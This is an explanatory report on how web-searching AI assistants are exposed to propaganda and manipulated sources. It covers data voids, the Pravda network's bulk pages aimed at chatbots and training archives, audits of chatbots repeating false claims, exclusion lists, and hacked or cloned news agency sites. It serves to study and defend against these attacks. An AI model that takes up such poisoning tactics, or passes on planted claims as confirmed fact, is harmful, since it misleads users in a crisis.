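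Some people and institutions kept full access throughout. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that in both shutdowns independent and reformist outlets stopped publishing, while a select group of channels linked to the state and the Revolutionary Guards continued. An assistant comparing sources on an air strike could have found several Iranian outlets that agreed, because the state had silenced those that might have disagreed.

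Foreign reporting can fill part of the gap, even for people inside the country. English Wikipedia remained reachable from Iran, and The Signpost reports that three Iranians thanked Wikipedia's editors for news of the war they could not get elsewhere. But some evidence comes out only later. The activist Maria Sarungi told Access Now that during Tanzania's five-day blackout in October 2025, people who had filmed killings could send their recordings abroad only in small batches. An AI answer written that week could not have used most of those recordings.

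### Articles removed from search results

In June 2025 the journalist Jack Poulson searched Google for the exact headline of a Freedom of the Press Foundation article and could not find it, though Bing and DuckDuckGo still listed it first. The article was about a technology executive's efforts to suppress Poulson's reporting on him. Two of Poulson's own articles were also missing from Google's results, which he discovered "by complete coincidence", as he says in 404 Media's *Journalist Discovers Google Vulnerability That Allowed People to Disappear Specific Pages*.

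Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole* traces the removals to a public form for reporting search results whose pages have disappeared or changed. Google's instructions for the form, *Refresh Outdated Content tool*, tell people not to use it for information that is still on a live page. Somebody had reported slightly altered versions of the articles' addresses, which led to error pages, and a bug made Google remove the real articles too. Whenever Google listed an article again, another request removed it. This went on from 7 May to 23 June, with nine requests against the foundation's article and 21 against Poulson's two.

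The foundation cancelled the active requests and got Google to list its article again. Google confirmed the abuse on 27 June and then introduced a fix. It said the problem had affected only "a tiny fraction of websites" but gave no number. Somebody had already publicly reported abuse of the same tool in 2023. On 1 August, two days after the foundation published its account, somebody tried the same method on that account and on a new article by Poulson. Google denied both requests. It keeps no record of who submits them, so the culprit remains unknown.

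False copyright claims are an older way to get reporting removed. Under US law, a search company avoids liability if it promptly removes a link after a valid copyright complaint, so it has a strong reason to comply and little reason to investigate at length. Someone claiming to represent the executive had already sent fraudulent complaints about Poulson's original article, but they failed. According to the foundation, other complainants have succeeded, sometimes with help from reputation-management companies. In 2022, Shreya Tewari of Lumen, a Harvard project that collects takedown notices, identified more than 30,000 suspicious complaints in which the senders had presented a backdated duplicate as the original and claimed that the real article was copied from it.

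There is no sign that whoever removed Poulson's articles was thinking of AI systems. Still, an assistant that relied on Google, or on a service that copies Google's results, could not have found the foundation's article, though it could have found it through Bing's index. The assistant would also have had no warning, because the search would still have returned a full list of other pages. Poulson noticed the gap because he knew the headline, but an assistant searching by topic does not know which pages to expect.

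### Publishers that turn AI crawlers away

Publishers are entitled to block AI systems from their sites, but blocking reliable pages helps attackers who want those systems to find false ones.

Most publishers use robots.txt, a file that lists the automated visitors a website does not want. Compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable and 710 it considers sources of misinformation. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the share of reputable sites doing so was 23%.

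Many of these rules concern the collection of training text, but 45% of the reputable sites also excluded ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it opens a page in response to a user's question. Fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. The sample contained about five working reputable sites for every working misinformation site. If ChatGPT obeyed all these rules, it could open fewer than three reputable sites for every misinformation site.

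This probably overstates the damage. An assistant does not pick sites at random, and it may find the same article through Bing or Brave, because most publishers still admit ordinary search crawlers. The researchers also did not test whether AI companies obey the rules. They did test which sites refused visits made under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Reputable and misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot at similar rates (24.8% and 25.6%), but reputable sites refused Anthropic-AI more often (18.0% compared with 10.2%). The study gives good evidence that reputable publishers object more often, but weaker evidence that AI systems end up with worse material. The loss would be most serious for a local event that only one newspaper has covered.

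Publishers have good reasons to object to AI crawlers. They earn money from readers who visit their sites, and chatbot users often don't. An AI company that uses their reporting without paying can compete with them for those readers, while its crawlers add to their server costs. In the European Union, companies may mine published text unless the owner has reserved its rights, and robots.txt is a common way to do that. Some publishers were reacting to Perplexity's conduct. In July 2024, a month after reports that its crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 sites in the study went from partly blocking the crawler to blocking it completely. Misinformation sites may lack the staff or knowledge to write such rules, and a site that exists to spread a message has little reason to keep crawlers out.

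### Withdrawn data services and paid access

Some companies have closed or started charging for the APIs that software uses to search their data. Besides Microsoft's closure of the Bing API, Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023, and Reddit began charging heavy users the same year. In 2024 Meta shut CrowdTangle, which journalists used to trace how posts spread on Facebook. The companies can fairly say that these services cost money to run and that others were profiting from them. But posts by witnesses are often the first evidence in a crisis. Higher fees are also more likely to exclude a small fact-checking group than a large AI company.

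Licences restore some of the lost access. OpenAI has agreements with the Associated Press and the Financial Times, among others. A licence helps pay for reporting. If it includes a direct feed of articles, the AI company can still receive them when the newspaper's website is down. But a licence does not ensure that the AI system uses the articles properly. When the Tow Center tested eight AI search tools in March 2025, some failed to identify articles correctly even though their makers had deals with the publishers.

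Licences also go mostly to large publishers. A regional newspaper that blocks every AI crawler may never get an offer from an AI company. In 2025, Cloudflare introduced a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. This could suit small publishers better than individual contracts if AI companies are willing to pay.

Robots.txt can set different rules for different parts of a site, so a publisher could also keep its archive closed to AI systems and let them read its emergency coverage. Few publishers use it this way. In the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, when reputable sites named an AI crawler, they barred it from the whole site in 98.4% of cases.

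## Filling gaps in coverage with false pages

When reputable newspapers keep AI crawlers out, or a shutdown silences them, other publishers can still write about the same events. In *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, blames publishers' blocks for a "massive void" that state-aligned media are filling. Many gaps have other causes. Few journalists cover small towns or remote front lines, and in the first hours of a disaster an adversary can publish false pages before anyone publishes true ones.

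### Why volume matters most on obscure subjects

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids in 2019 as a weakness of search engines. A search engine returns the pages that best match a query, even when those pages are bad. The same thing happens when a chatbot runs the search.

Suppose a propaganda network publishes one false story on 30 websites, and an assistant reads the top five results for each query. The copies will probably never reach the top five for a query about a presidential election, because thousands of pages from established newsrooms also match it. But for a query about a village that one local reporter covers, they can take four of the five places. These four copies look like four publishers confirming each other, so an assistant that compares its sources will accept the false story.

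Once those places are full, another copy adds nothing. A network gains more by covering thousands of different subjects, because it can't know which obscure question somebody will ask next.

An invented event tends to create a data void, because newspapers rarely report that something did not happen. In July 2026, Russia's defence ministry announced that its troops had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that assesses news sites, says they had not. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes how two AI models responded to the claim, which only sites aligned with the Russian state had covered. Mistral Large kept changing its answer over eight attempts. Once it simply confirmed that Russia had taken the village. Another time it found no evidence, because the Institute for the Study of War, a US group that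 tracks the front line, had not listed Volnoye among recently captured places. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the Russian ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to fill the web with such pages is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, lists sites aimed at 49 countries and others devoted to subjects such as NATO and Donald Trump. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

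The sites publish almost no original writing. *Link by link*, an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that they mostly republish posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and articles from Russian state media. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year. This figure counts copies and translations, so the number of distinct stories must be far smaller. NewsGuard identified 207 provably false claims on the sites over about three years.

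Few people read the false pages. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably writing for AI models. That is plausible, but readership would be just as low if a contractor were producing the pages for a client who pays by the page.

Wikipedia also links to the network's pages. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the company CheckFirst report 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions. Almost four fifths of the links were in the Russian edition (922) and the Ukrainian edition (580), often in biographies and chronologies of the war. The English edition, which has about seven million articles, had 133.

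Nobody has shown that the network placed these links. A volunteer who needed a source for a local event could have found one of its sites through a search and cited it in good faith. Still, the network copies outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, so the links can bring in material that Wikipedia's editors would have rejected if it had been cited from the original outlet.

### Effects through search and effects through training

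A false page can affect an AI answer through live search as soon as a search engine indexes it, though the AI company can stop this by excluding the site. The page can also enter the training data for the company's next model. That takes months, so the immediate danger during a crisis comes through search. But a model trained on the page may repeat the falsehood without a link showing its source. DFRLab argues that only complete retraining can then remove it. This is probably too strong, because good retrieved evidence can override what a model learned, but the company has no simple way to delete a single falsehood from a model.

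Common Crawl, a public web archive, is a main source of training text, especially for smaller developers. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that the archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 of the network's pages in English a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl has roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up only one page in 50,000. Their share of the pages about a single Ukrainian village could be much higher. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the network's settings, which admit crawlers and give them a directory of pages to collect.

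DFRLab also tested whether archived propaganda ends up in a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 RT article about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had stored at least 17 times. But the researchers could not get it to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Developers filter and deduplicate what they take from Common Crawl, which may explain the difference.

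Llama's training text ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The audit therefore shows that Pravda pages are available for training, but not that any model has learned from them. Even a model that can complete the RT text may still reject the claim when asked about it.

The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models with no access to search. Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. The institute used a Claude model to mark the answers, which could have favoured Anthropic, although disinformation experts validated the marking. The ranking reflects what the models learned and how their makers trained them to respond, so it can't predict how they would handle a newly published false page.

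Audits of chatbots that can search the web mix the two effects. In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard found that about 151 of 450 answers repeated a false claim that the Pravda network had spread. Only 56 answers, some of them rebuttals, linked to one of the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cited sources, which accounts for some of these. The rest could have come from other sites carrying the same claim, from training, or from a model's tendency to accept the premise of a question. NewsGuard's 33% figure therefore measures how often chatbots repeated the network's claims, and only some of those failures can be traced to its pages.

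### Six audits side by side

Between March 2025 and October 2026, six audits asked AI systems about false or contested claims that mostly served the Russian state. Their headline figures range from 5% to 71%. NewsGuard and GDI ran two. The Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review published a third, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). The British think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The study's lead researcher summarises the results in *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) compared chatbots with search engines, using claims from NewsGuard. The Armenian news outlet CivilNet published the sixth, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*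 (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026).

| Audit | Systems | Questions | Languages | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 false claims, each put as a neutral question, a leading question and a request designed to produce misinformation; 450 answers | English | 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% rebutted it, 18.22% gave no real answer |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 4 chatbots | 13 questions: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on narrow details; 416 answers | English, from Britain and Switzerland | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited the Pravda network |
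| Miller for Demos, July 2026 | 5 models | 50 claims from ten articles by one sanctioned group; 3,000 answers | English, German, French | 16.6% served the propaganda, 30.9% did not warn about the source, 52% rejected the claim |
| NPR with NewsGuard, August 2026 | 6 chatbots, 4 search engines | 15 false claims, each put as a neutral and a leading question; 180 chatbot answers | English | Chatbots rebutted about three quarters |
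| Hovhannisyan and colleagues, September 2026 | 4 free chatbots | 7 claims, each put as a neutral question, a leading question and a role-play request; 504 answers | Armenian, Russian, English | Propaganda in 7.2% of neutral, 4.2% of leading and 53.3% of role-play answers |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage; 128 answers from each model | English in the quoted answers | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

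### Why the figures differ

CivilNet's results depended heavily on what the tester asked for. The same four chatbots produced propaganda in 7.2% of answers to neutral questions and in 53.3% when the tester told them, for example, to write as a pro-Russian analyst. Averaged over all three kinds of request, the rate was about 21.5%. The 53.3% is relevant to stopping propagandists from using chatbots as writers, while the 7.2% is more relevant to somebody checking a rumour, who has not asked for propaganda. One third of the requests in NewsGuard's 2025 audit were also designed to produce misinformation, so its overall figure overstates the risk to an honest user. Because NPR left such requests out, its better result is not good evidence of progress since 2025.

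The subject of the question matters at least as much. Of the 12 wrong answers CivilNet recorded to neutral questions, 11 concerned one claim, that world-famous artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. The claim came from doctored videos of two rock singers that spread in March 2026. CivilNet had debunked the videos, but months later the chatbots still answered yes in 11 of 24 attempts. Gemini added names that were not in the original story. A question this broad is hard to mark, though, because a yes is wrong only if no well-known artist has ever criticised him. CivilNet found no such criticism by the artists the chatbots named.

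Alyukov and colleagues found a similar pattern. All 34 answers that cited the Pravda network were responses to either the highly specific questions taken from NewsGuard or questions the researchers had written to match details found only in the network's own stories. GDI went furthest, choosing its questions because mainstream outlets had not covered the subject. Its 70% failure rate is useful for estimating what happens inside a data void, but not for questions about the war in general.

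The audits also count caveats differently. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then warned that nobody had confirmed it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%. For Mistral, the figures were 20% and 48%. Answers that presented the claim as true made up about 20% of Claude's 128 answers and about 34% of Mistral's 128. Counting only these answers brings GDI's results much closer to NewsGuard's. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether the chatbot had confirmed the claim.

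In NPR's test, Meta AI told the user that the French magazine Le Point had reported on Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France after medical treatment. The magazine had not reported this. The claim came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped after the first would have been misinformed.

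Old questions also become easier for chatbots to answer correctly. Alyukov and colleagues used five of NewsGuard's questions about seven weeks after its report appeared, and found a far lower overall rate of repeated false claims than NewsGuard had. In November 2025, Alena Radina, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. One of the questions was why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network, which he had not done. Six of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audit had repeated that claim as fact. Better models may explain part of the change, but so may the publicity around the audit, which produced reliable pages about claims that few such pages had covered.

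The chatbots did well in NPR's test, but NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of all 15 claims, and some of the claims were months old. In the first hours after an attack, chatbots would have no fact-check to find, which seriously limits what the test can show about their performance in a crisis.

The choice of model affects the results too. The Demos study tested five models, including GPT-4.1 Mini. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that it had retired this model and had only ever offered it to developers. Mistral likewise distinguished the bare model in the study from its finished product. The Demos figures are therefore better evidence about software that other companies build on cheap models than about the current ChatGPT. Still, all five models cited the group favourably at least once, so sanctions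 against an organisation don't keep its material out of AI answers.

In a study that NPR describes, AI models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with low media freedom. In a 2026 example from NewsGuard, a tester asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Mandarin about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. DeepSeek cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Languages with fewer independent newsrooms have more data voids, so audits in English probably understate the problem for much of the world.

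The audits cannot measure how often ordinary users receive propaganda, because they all start from claims the testers already knew to be false or disputed. Google made this objection to NPR, calling the test questions "rare". They are rare, but people ask rare questions when something unusual has happened. AI companies could show how common such questions are by publishing figures on what users ask, as Alyukov and colleagues suggest.

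### Chatbots compared with search engines

A failure rate of one in four means little unless we know how people would have fared without a chatbot. Of the six, only NPR tested this, and it found that chatbots failed less often than search engines. Its reporters counted a chatbot answer as a failure if it did not challenge the false claim at all, and a page of search results as a failure if every relevant link repeated the claim uncritically.

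One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, so the search results may have looked worse than those an American or British reader would usually see. The comparison also does not account for the chance that someone looking at ten links will notice that the sites are unfamiliar. Even so, the test does not support the idea that people would be safer going back to ordinary search. The chatbots cited state-controlled media about as often as the search engines linked to it, and the chatbots sometimes assessed how credible their sources were.

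The AI summaries above search results rebutted most of the false claims, but they did worse than the chatbots and failed to challenge claims more often than the search engines did. Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to rebut the claims, although they appeared for fewer than half the questions. Google's did much better. This result deserves more attention than the chatbot figures, because far more people see AI summaries than ask chatbots for news.

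### The dispute over grooming

The American Sunlight Project introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda to influence large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Whether this is happening depends on whether the term refers to trying to influence the models or succeeding.

There is good evidence that people have attempted this. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Stronger evidence comes from files leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, British and EU sanctions. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files, including plans for imitation Wikipedias about Germany and Armenia meant to influence both search engines and chatbots. Hosting records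 confirmed that the 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots existed. *Projects 2026*, on Khodorkovsky's blog, translates one of the plans, which sets a monthly target of "training" six AI platforms on the agency's edited articles, 500 times for each country. An outside company can't train ChatGPT directly, so this may mean little more than feeding the articles to chatbots.

These files show what a contractor promised its client, but not that it succeeded. The agency is not the company behind the Pravda network. A hosting company suspended three imitation Wikipedia sites about Armenia on 9 June 2026, two days after Pashinyan won the election.

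Alyukov and colleagues doubt that grooming explains what chatbots say. They argue that if flooding the web had changed the models, references to the Pravda network should have turned up across all kinds of questions, but they found them almost only where mainstream coverage was missing. They add that the network translates pro-Russian material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, rather than concentrating on gaps. They warn that Russian propagandists exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and that alarm about disinformation can lower trust in reliable news. Radina likewise asks whether the concern has become a moral panic. *Link by link* mentions another ISD study, which found that popular models rarely cite the network.

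Alyukov and colleagues offer convincing evidence against the claim that Russia has already changed what chatbots say on most subjects, but their evidence against the possibility of deliberate manipulation inside data voids is much weaker. A network that publishes millions of pages about everything will fill many gaps without looking for them, and the references would then appear exactly where the researchers found them. They accept that they can't rule this out entirely. Their test, run in April 2025, also came too early to detect much effect on training, because Common Crawl still held only 37 of the network's articles in November 2024.

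The evidence so far suggests that Russian contractors are trying to influence AI models, and that their pages sometimes shape answers on thinly covered subjects through search. Nobody appears to have shown yet that the Pravda network has a lasting effect on models through training. If gaps in coverage arise by accident, reliable publishers can shrink the problem by filling the most important ones, but an adversary who is looking for gaps will move on to others.

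### Exclusion lists

An AI company can block its system from retrieving pages from a list of sites. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Blocking them reduced the number of matched answers with those sites in the search results from 30 of 34 to one. But it made no clear difference to Claude's conclusions. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

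GDI tested too few answers to prove that lists don't help, but there are good reasons to expect little from lists alone. A claim on a listed site usually appears on other sites too. Demos found material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice behind 437 different links, on a group of sites that made one source look like many. NewsGuard warns that the Pravda network keeps adding addresses, and that blocking all of them would still leave the Telegram channels and state media it copies from. Removing a state outlet can also hide where a claim came from. Claude could warn its reader about the Volnoye claim because it identified every report as coming from Russian state media. If it had found only an unlisted copy, it might have treated the copy as independent reporting.

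Lists of propaganda sites are more useful before training. A developer loses little by leaving out a known site's pages, and has more time to check the list than during breaking news. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl for this purpose.

Somebody also has to decide which sites go on the block-list. Governments have legal powers and intelligence that private groups lack, and sanctions at least come with published reasons and a right to challenge them in court. But a global AI company that accepts one government's list will find it harder to refuse another's. Russia, which deleted The Moscow Times and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty from its domain records, would presumably want both outlets on any list that applied to its citizens. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* attacks the Demos report for recommending block-lists, which it calls state censorship, and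 objects that the study's funder helped design Britain's online safety law. The post is hostile, but it is fair to ask who pays for research that recommends new controls on information.

Private organizations that rate news sites have interests too. NewsGuard, for example, publishes alarming audits and sells data meant to solve the problem they describe. Conservative publishers in the United States have accused both NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) of political bias. AI companies make the final decision about which sites to exclude, usually without telling users which ones.

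The most defensible list would cover sites that a hostile state can be shown to control secretly. Investigators can test for this with company records and hosting data, as Viginum did with the Pravda network, without judging whether a site's politics are acceptable. The AI company should publish the list and let site owners appeal. Such a narrow list would miss many unreliable sites, but it would be much harder to use against ordinary journalism.

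### Source ratings

A rating lets the system keep a source but treat it with more suspicion. This suits wartime questions better than excluding the source, because the claims of Russia's defence ministry are themselves news. An assistant can report the claim, name the ministry and say whether anyone else has confirmed it.

In *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, NewsGuard reports that adding two of its datasets to commercial language models "completely eliminated" false claims from their answers about a set of Russian falsehoods. The ten leading chatbots had repeated these falsehoods in one answer out of five. NewsGuard sells the datasets, and it builds its tests from its own catalogue of false claims. A system that can look up a falsehood in a catalogue should reject it, so the experiment provides little evidence about falsehoods that nobody has catalogued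 yet.

*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, is somewhat better support for the general approach because it describes university research. Matthew DeVerna and his colleagues found that leading models checked facts poorly even with web search and advanced reasoning, but did better when given selected, high-quality evidence. Someone still has to collect that evidence before a user asks the question.

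Ratings also favour established publishers. The blog that Georgia's foreign ministry moved to in 2008 would have had no rating, and neither would a page that a town put up an hour after a bridge collapsed. A system that treats unrated pages as unreliable may discard the only true report, but one that trusts them can be fooled by a propagandist who opens a new site. An assistant could partly solve this problem by checking whether a known official account links to the new page.

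### Publishing reliable pages early

Filling the gap with true pages helps search engines, chatbots and human readers, and doesn't require maintaining a list of banned sites. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search companies work with reputable newsrooms to cover likely data voids in advance, and that they pass a warning to the chatbot when a query leads to one. Some search engines already show people such warnings, but inconsistently.

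One reliable page can be enough to fill a gap in coverage, even if it is in another language. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that AI tools had found him a rebuttal that existed only in Turkish. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich also told NPR that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once the fact-checks are in the training text. A newsroom that debunks an obscure rumour can therefore help people who never visit its site. But propagandists can invent claims faster than reporters can investigate them, as Operation Overload showed.

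With regular, complete reports, publishers can counter false claims without rebutting each one. The Institute for the Study of War publishes regular assessments of captured territory, and Mistral's best answer about Volnoye relied on the fact that they had not mentioned the village. No one had needed to write an article denying the claim. A transport ministry could likewise publish the status of every major bridge each hour, with the time of the last check. If a false report then said that the bridge in town X had fallen, an assistant would find a current official page that listed it as open. The ministry would have to start before the crisis, so that search engines have already indexed the page and revisit it often, and it would have to let AI systems access its website.

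## Altering or imitating a trusted source

If a transport ministry publishes the state of every bridge each hour, AI assistants can rely on that page, and an adversary has a strong reason to alter it. One false sentence there could do more damage than thirty new websites with the same claim, because most defences assess the publisher rather than the statement. Search engines rank a page partly on its site's record. Rating services score whole publishers, so an article planted on a newspaper's site gets the newspaper's score. Readers also judge an article by its publisher when they recognise the name. After one intrusion in Lithuania, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team of the EU's institutions, concluded that the attackers had probably used two news sites with no known record of deliberate disinformation, so a list of propaganda sites would not have included them.

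A false report on a trusted site also spreads further, because other newsrooms copy it. This is particularly true of news agencies, whose main business is supplying stories to other media.

### Two hacked news agencies

At 00:13 on 24 May 2017, hackers posted a false report on the website of the government-run Qatar News Agency. It quoted a speech that the emir had supposedly given at a military ceremony the day before. According to Doha News, it quoted him as saying that Qatar had "tensions" with the new US administration, that its relations with Israel were "good" and that there was "no wisdom in harboring hostility toward Iran". The emir attended the ceremony, but witnesses said he gave no speech. The hackers also took over the agency's Twitter account and posted that the foreign minister had ordered Gulf ambassadors to leave within 24 hours.

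Qatari investigators said the intruders had entered the agency's network on 19 April. *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* reports that the intruders apparently collected staff passwords, which would have let them post stories through the editorial system as the agency's journalists did.

*Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office, gives the government's account of the correction. Within 45 minutes, the government had sent denials to broadcasters and other media in the region. Most accepted them, but media in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept quoting the remarks. The agency's site was down for several hours, so anyone who checked there would have found no correction.

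On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Egypt and several other countries cut ties with Qatar, partly because of the false remarks, according to the Reuters story *Qatar investigation finds state news agency hacked* (The Express Tribune, 2017). The dispute lasted until 5 January 2021, according to Baker McKenzie's *GCC and Egypt sign the Al-Ula Declaration ending the Qatar boycott*. These governments had older complaints against Qatar, so the false remarks were probably more a pretext than a cause. US intelligence officials told the Washington Post that the Emirates had orchestrated the hack, which the Emirates denied.

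The denial came within 45 minutes, but broadcasters kept using the story. No chatbot that could compare news sources existed in 2017, but one checking the quotation that morning would have found outlets in two countries agreeing on it, all relying on one planted report.

The Polish Press Agency (PAP) had a similar intrusion on Friday 31 May 2024, the week before elections to the European Parliament. At 14:00 its service carried a report that Poland would announce a partial mobilisation on 1 July, call up 200,000 people and send them to Ukraine. PAP withdrew the report after eight minutes, according to an Associated Press story in The Independent. The report appeared again at 14:20, and PAP withdrew it again. According to Notes from Poland's *Fake Polish Press Agency reports on sending troops to Ukraine* (2024), the government first denied the report 15 minutes after it first appeared. PAP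 said its staff had neither written nor sent either report. Polish ministers blamed Russia.

One of those ministers, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said it took only two minutes to identify the message as false, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Polish state news agency hit by cyber attack*. If so, most of the delay came after somebody had noticed the problem.

The denial worked better than Qatar's, probably because no large broadcaster wanted to keep the story in the news. But an AI system looking for background would have found some genuine support for the false report. Earlier that week, Poland's foreign minister had said that the government "should not rule out" sending troops to Ukraine, which could have made the mobilisation seem plausible.

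Several chatbots could search the web by then. The news reports of the incident do not describe any AI system repeating the false story, but journalists wrote them the same day, before anyone was likely to have tested for it. An AI company that receives an agency's stories through a licensed feed will also receive the planted ones, so it has to process cancellations as quickly as stories.

### Ghostwriter

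The security company Mandiant uses the name Ghostwriter for a campaign of break-ins and forgeries aimed mainly at Lithuania, Latvia and Poland. Mandiant's *Ghostwriter Update* lists 34 operations between 2016 and March 2021, 20 of which involved a compromised website. Most of the false stories were meant to discredit NATO. One claimed that German soldiers had desecrated a Jewish cemetery in Kaunas. On the website of Poland's War Studies Academy, the intruders posted a forged letter from its commander urging Polish troops to resist an American occupation. Mandiant attributed part of the campaign to a suspected state-sponsored espionage group, and later to Belarus, according to WTOP's *Report implicates Belarus in anti-NATO cyber campaign* (2021).

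Some planted stories stayed online only briefly. On 18 January 2018, intruders used the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt to publish a false accusation of sexual harassment against the defence minister. The Baltic Times' *Fake news on Lithuanian defense minister planted on news portal* (2018) reports that the editors removed the story after five minutes. Two years later, a fake story about an American officer with coronavirus stayed up for about ten minutes on the website of the newspaper Kauno Diena, according to LRT's *Coronavirus hackers post fake story about infected US soldier in Lithuania*.

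Deleting the page did not end the operation, though. Mandiant's *'Ghostwriter' Influence Campaign* describes articles, mostly in English, that cited the forgeries as evidence and ran under the names of at least 14 invented journalists, analysts and local residents. These appeared on websites that accept outside contributions, where the hacked newspaper could not delete them. Mandiant also found copies of some of the planted articles in web archives and caches.

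The intruders also seem to have replaced the text of existing articles in some cases, instead of adding new ones. An altered article keeps its address and its links from other sites, so a search engine that already ranked the page would have had little basis for flagging it.

An operation in February 2021 planted a false story in three sources in turn. A post on the Twitter account of a Polish education official announced a supposed prostitution scandal in the army. An official-looking response then appeared on the website of the speaker of parliament, followed by an article on the website of the weekly Tygodnik Solidarność that cited both. Mandiant suggests that the order may have been meant to imitate the way a real scandal comes out. An AI assistant looking for confirmation would have found the same false story in three apparently genuine sources.

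Careless writing exposed some of the forgeries. Intruders used an administrator's account to publish a story about poisoned American troops on the site of the Baltic news agency BNS. The agency compared the Lithuanian text with a Russian version and concluded that somebody had written the story in Russian and translated it with mistakes, according to the Lithuania Tribune's *Police opens probe into hacking of BNS system*. Better machine translation has since made this clue less useful. Old passwords were a more basic weakness. Intruders used a former employee's login to publish a false story about NATO invading Belarus on the Kaunas news site Kas Vyksta Kaune, as DFRLab's *#BalticBrief* explains.

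All 34 operations took place before the release of ChatGPT, so they show what could happen to an AI assistant and not what did.

### Doppelganger and other copies of real newspapers

An adversary who cannot break into a newspaper's website can build a copy of it. In July 2017, two months after the Qatar hack, Reuters reported that six Arab countries had asked FIFA, football's governing body, to take the 2022 World Cup away from Qatar. Reuters told readers that it had not seen the countries' letter. Its source was an interview with FIFA's president that it attributed to The Local, a news site, but the interview was actually on a newly registered website made to look like The Local's. FIFA denied receiving any such request and Reuters withdrew the story, but many news organisations had already used it.

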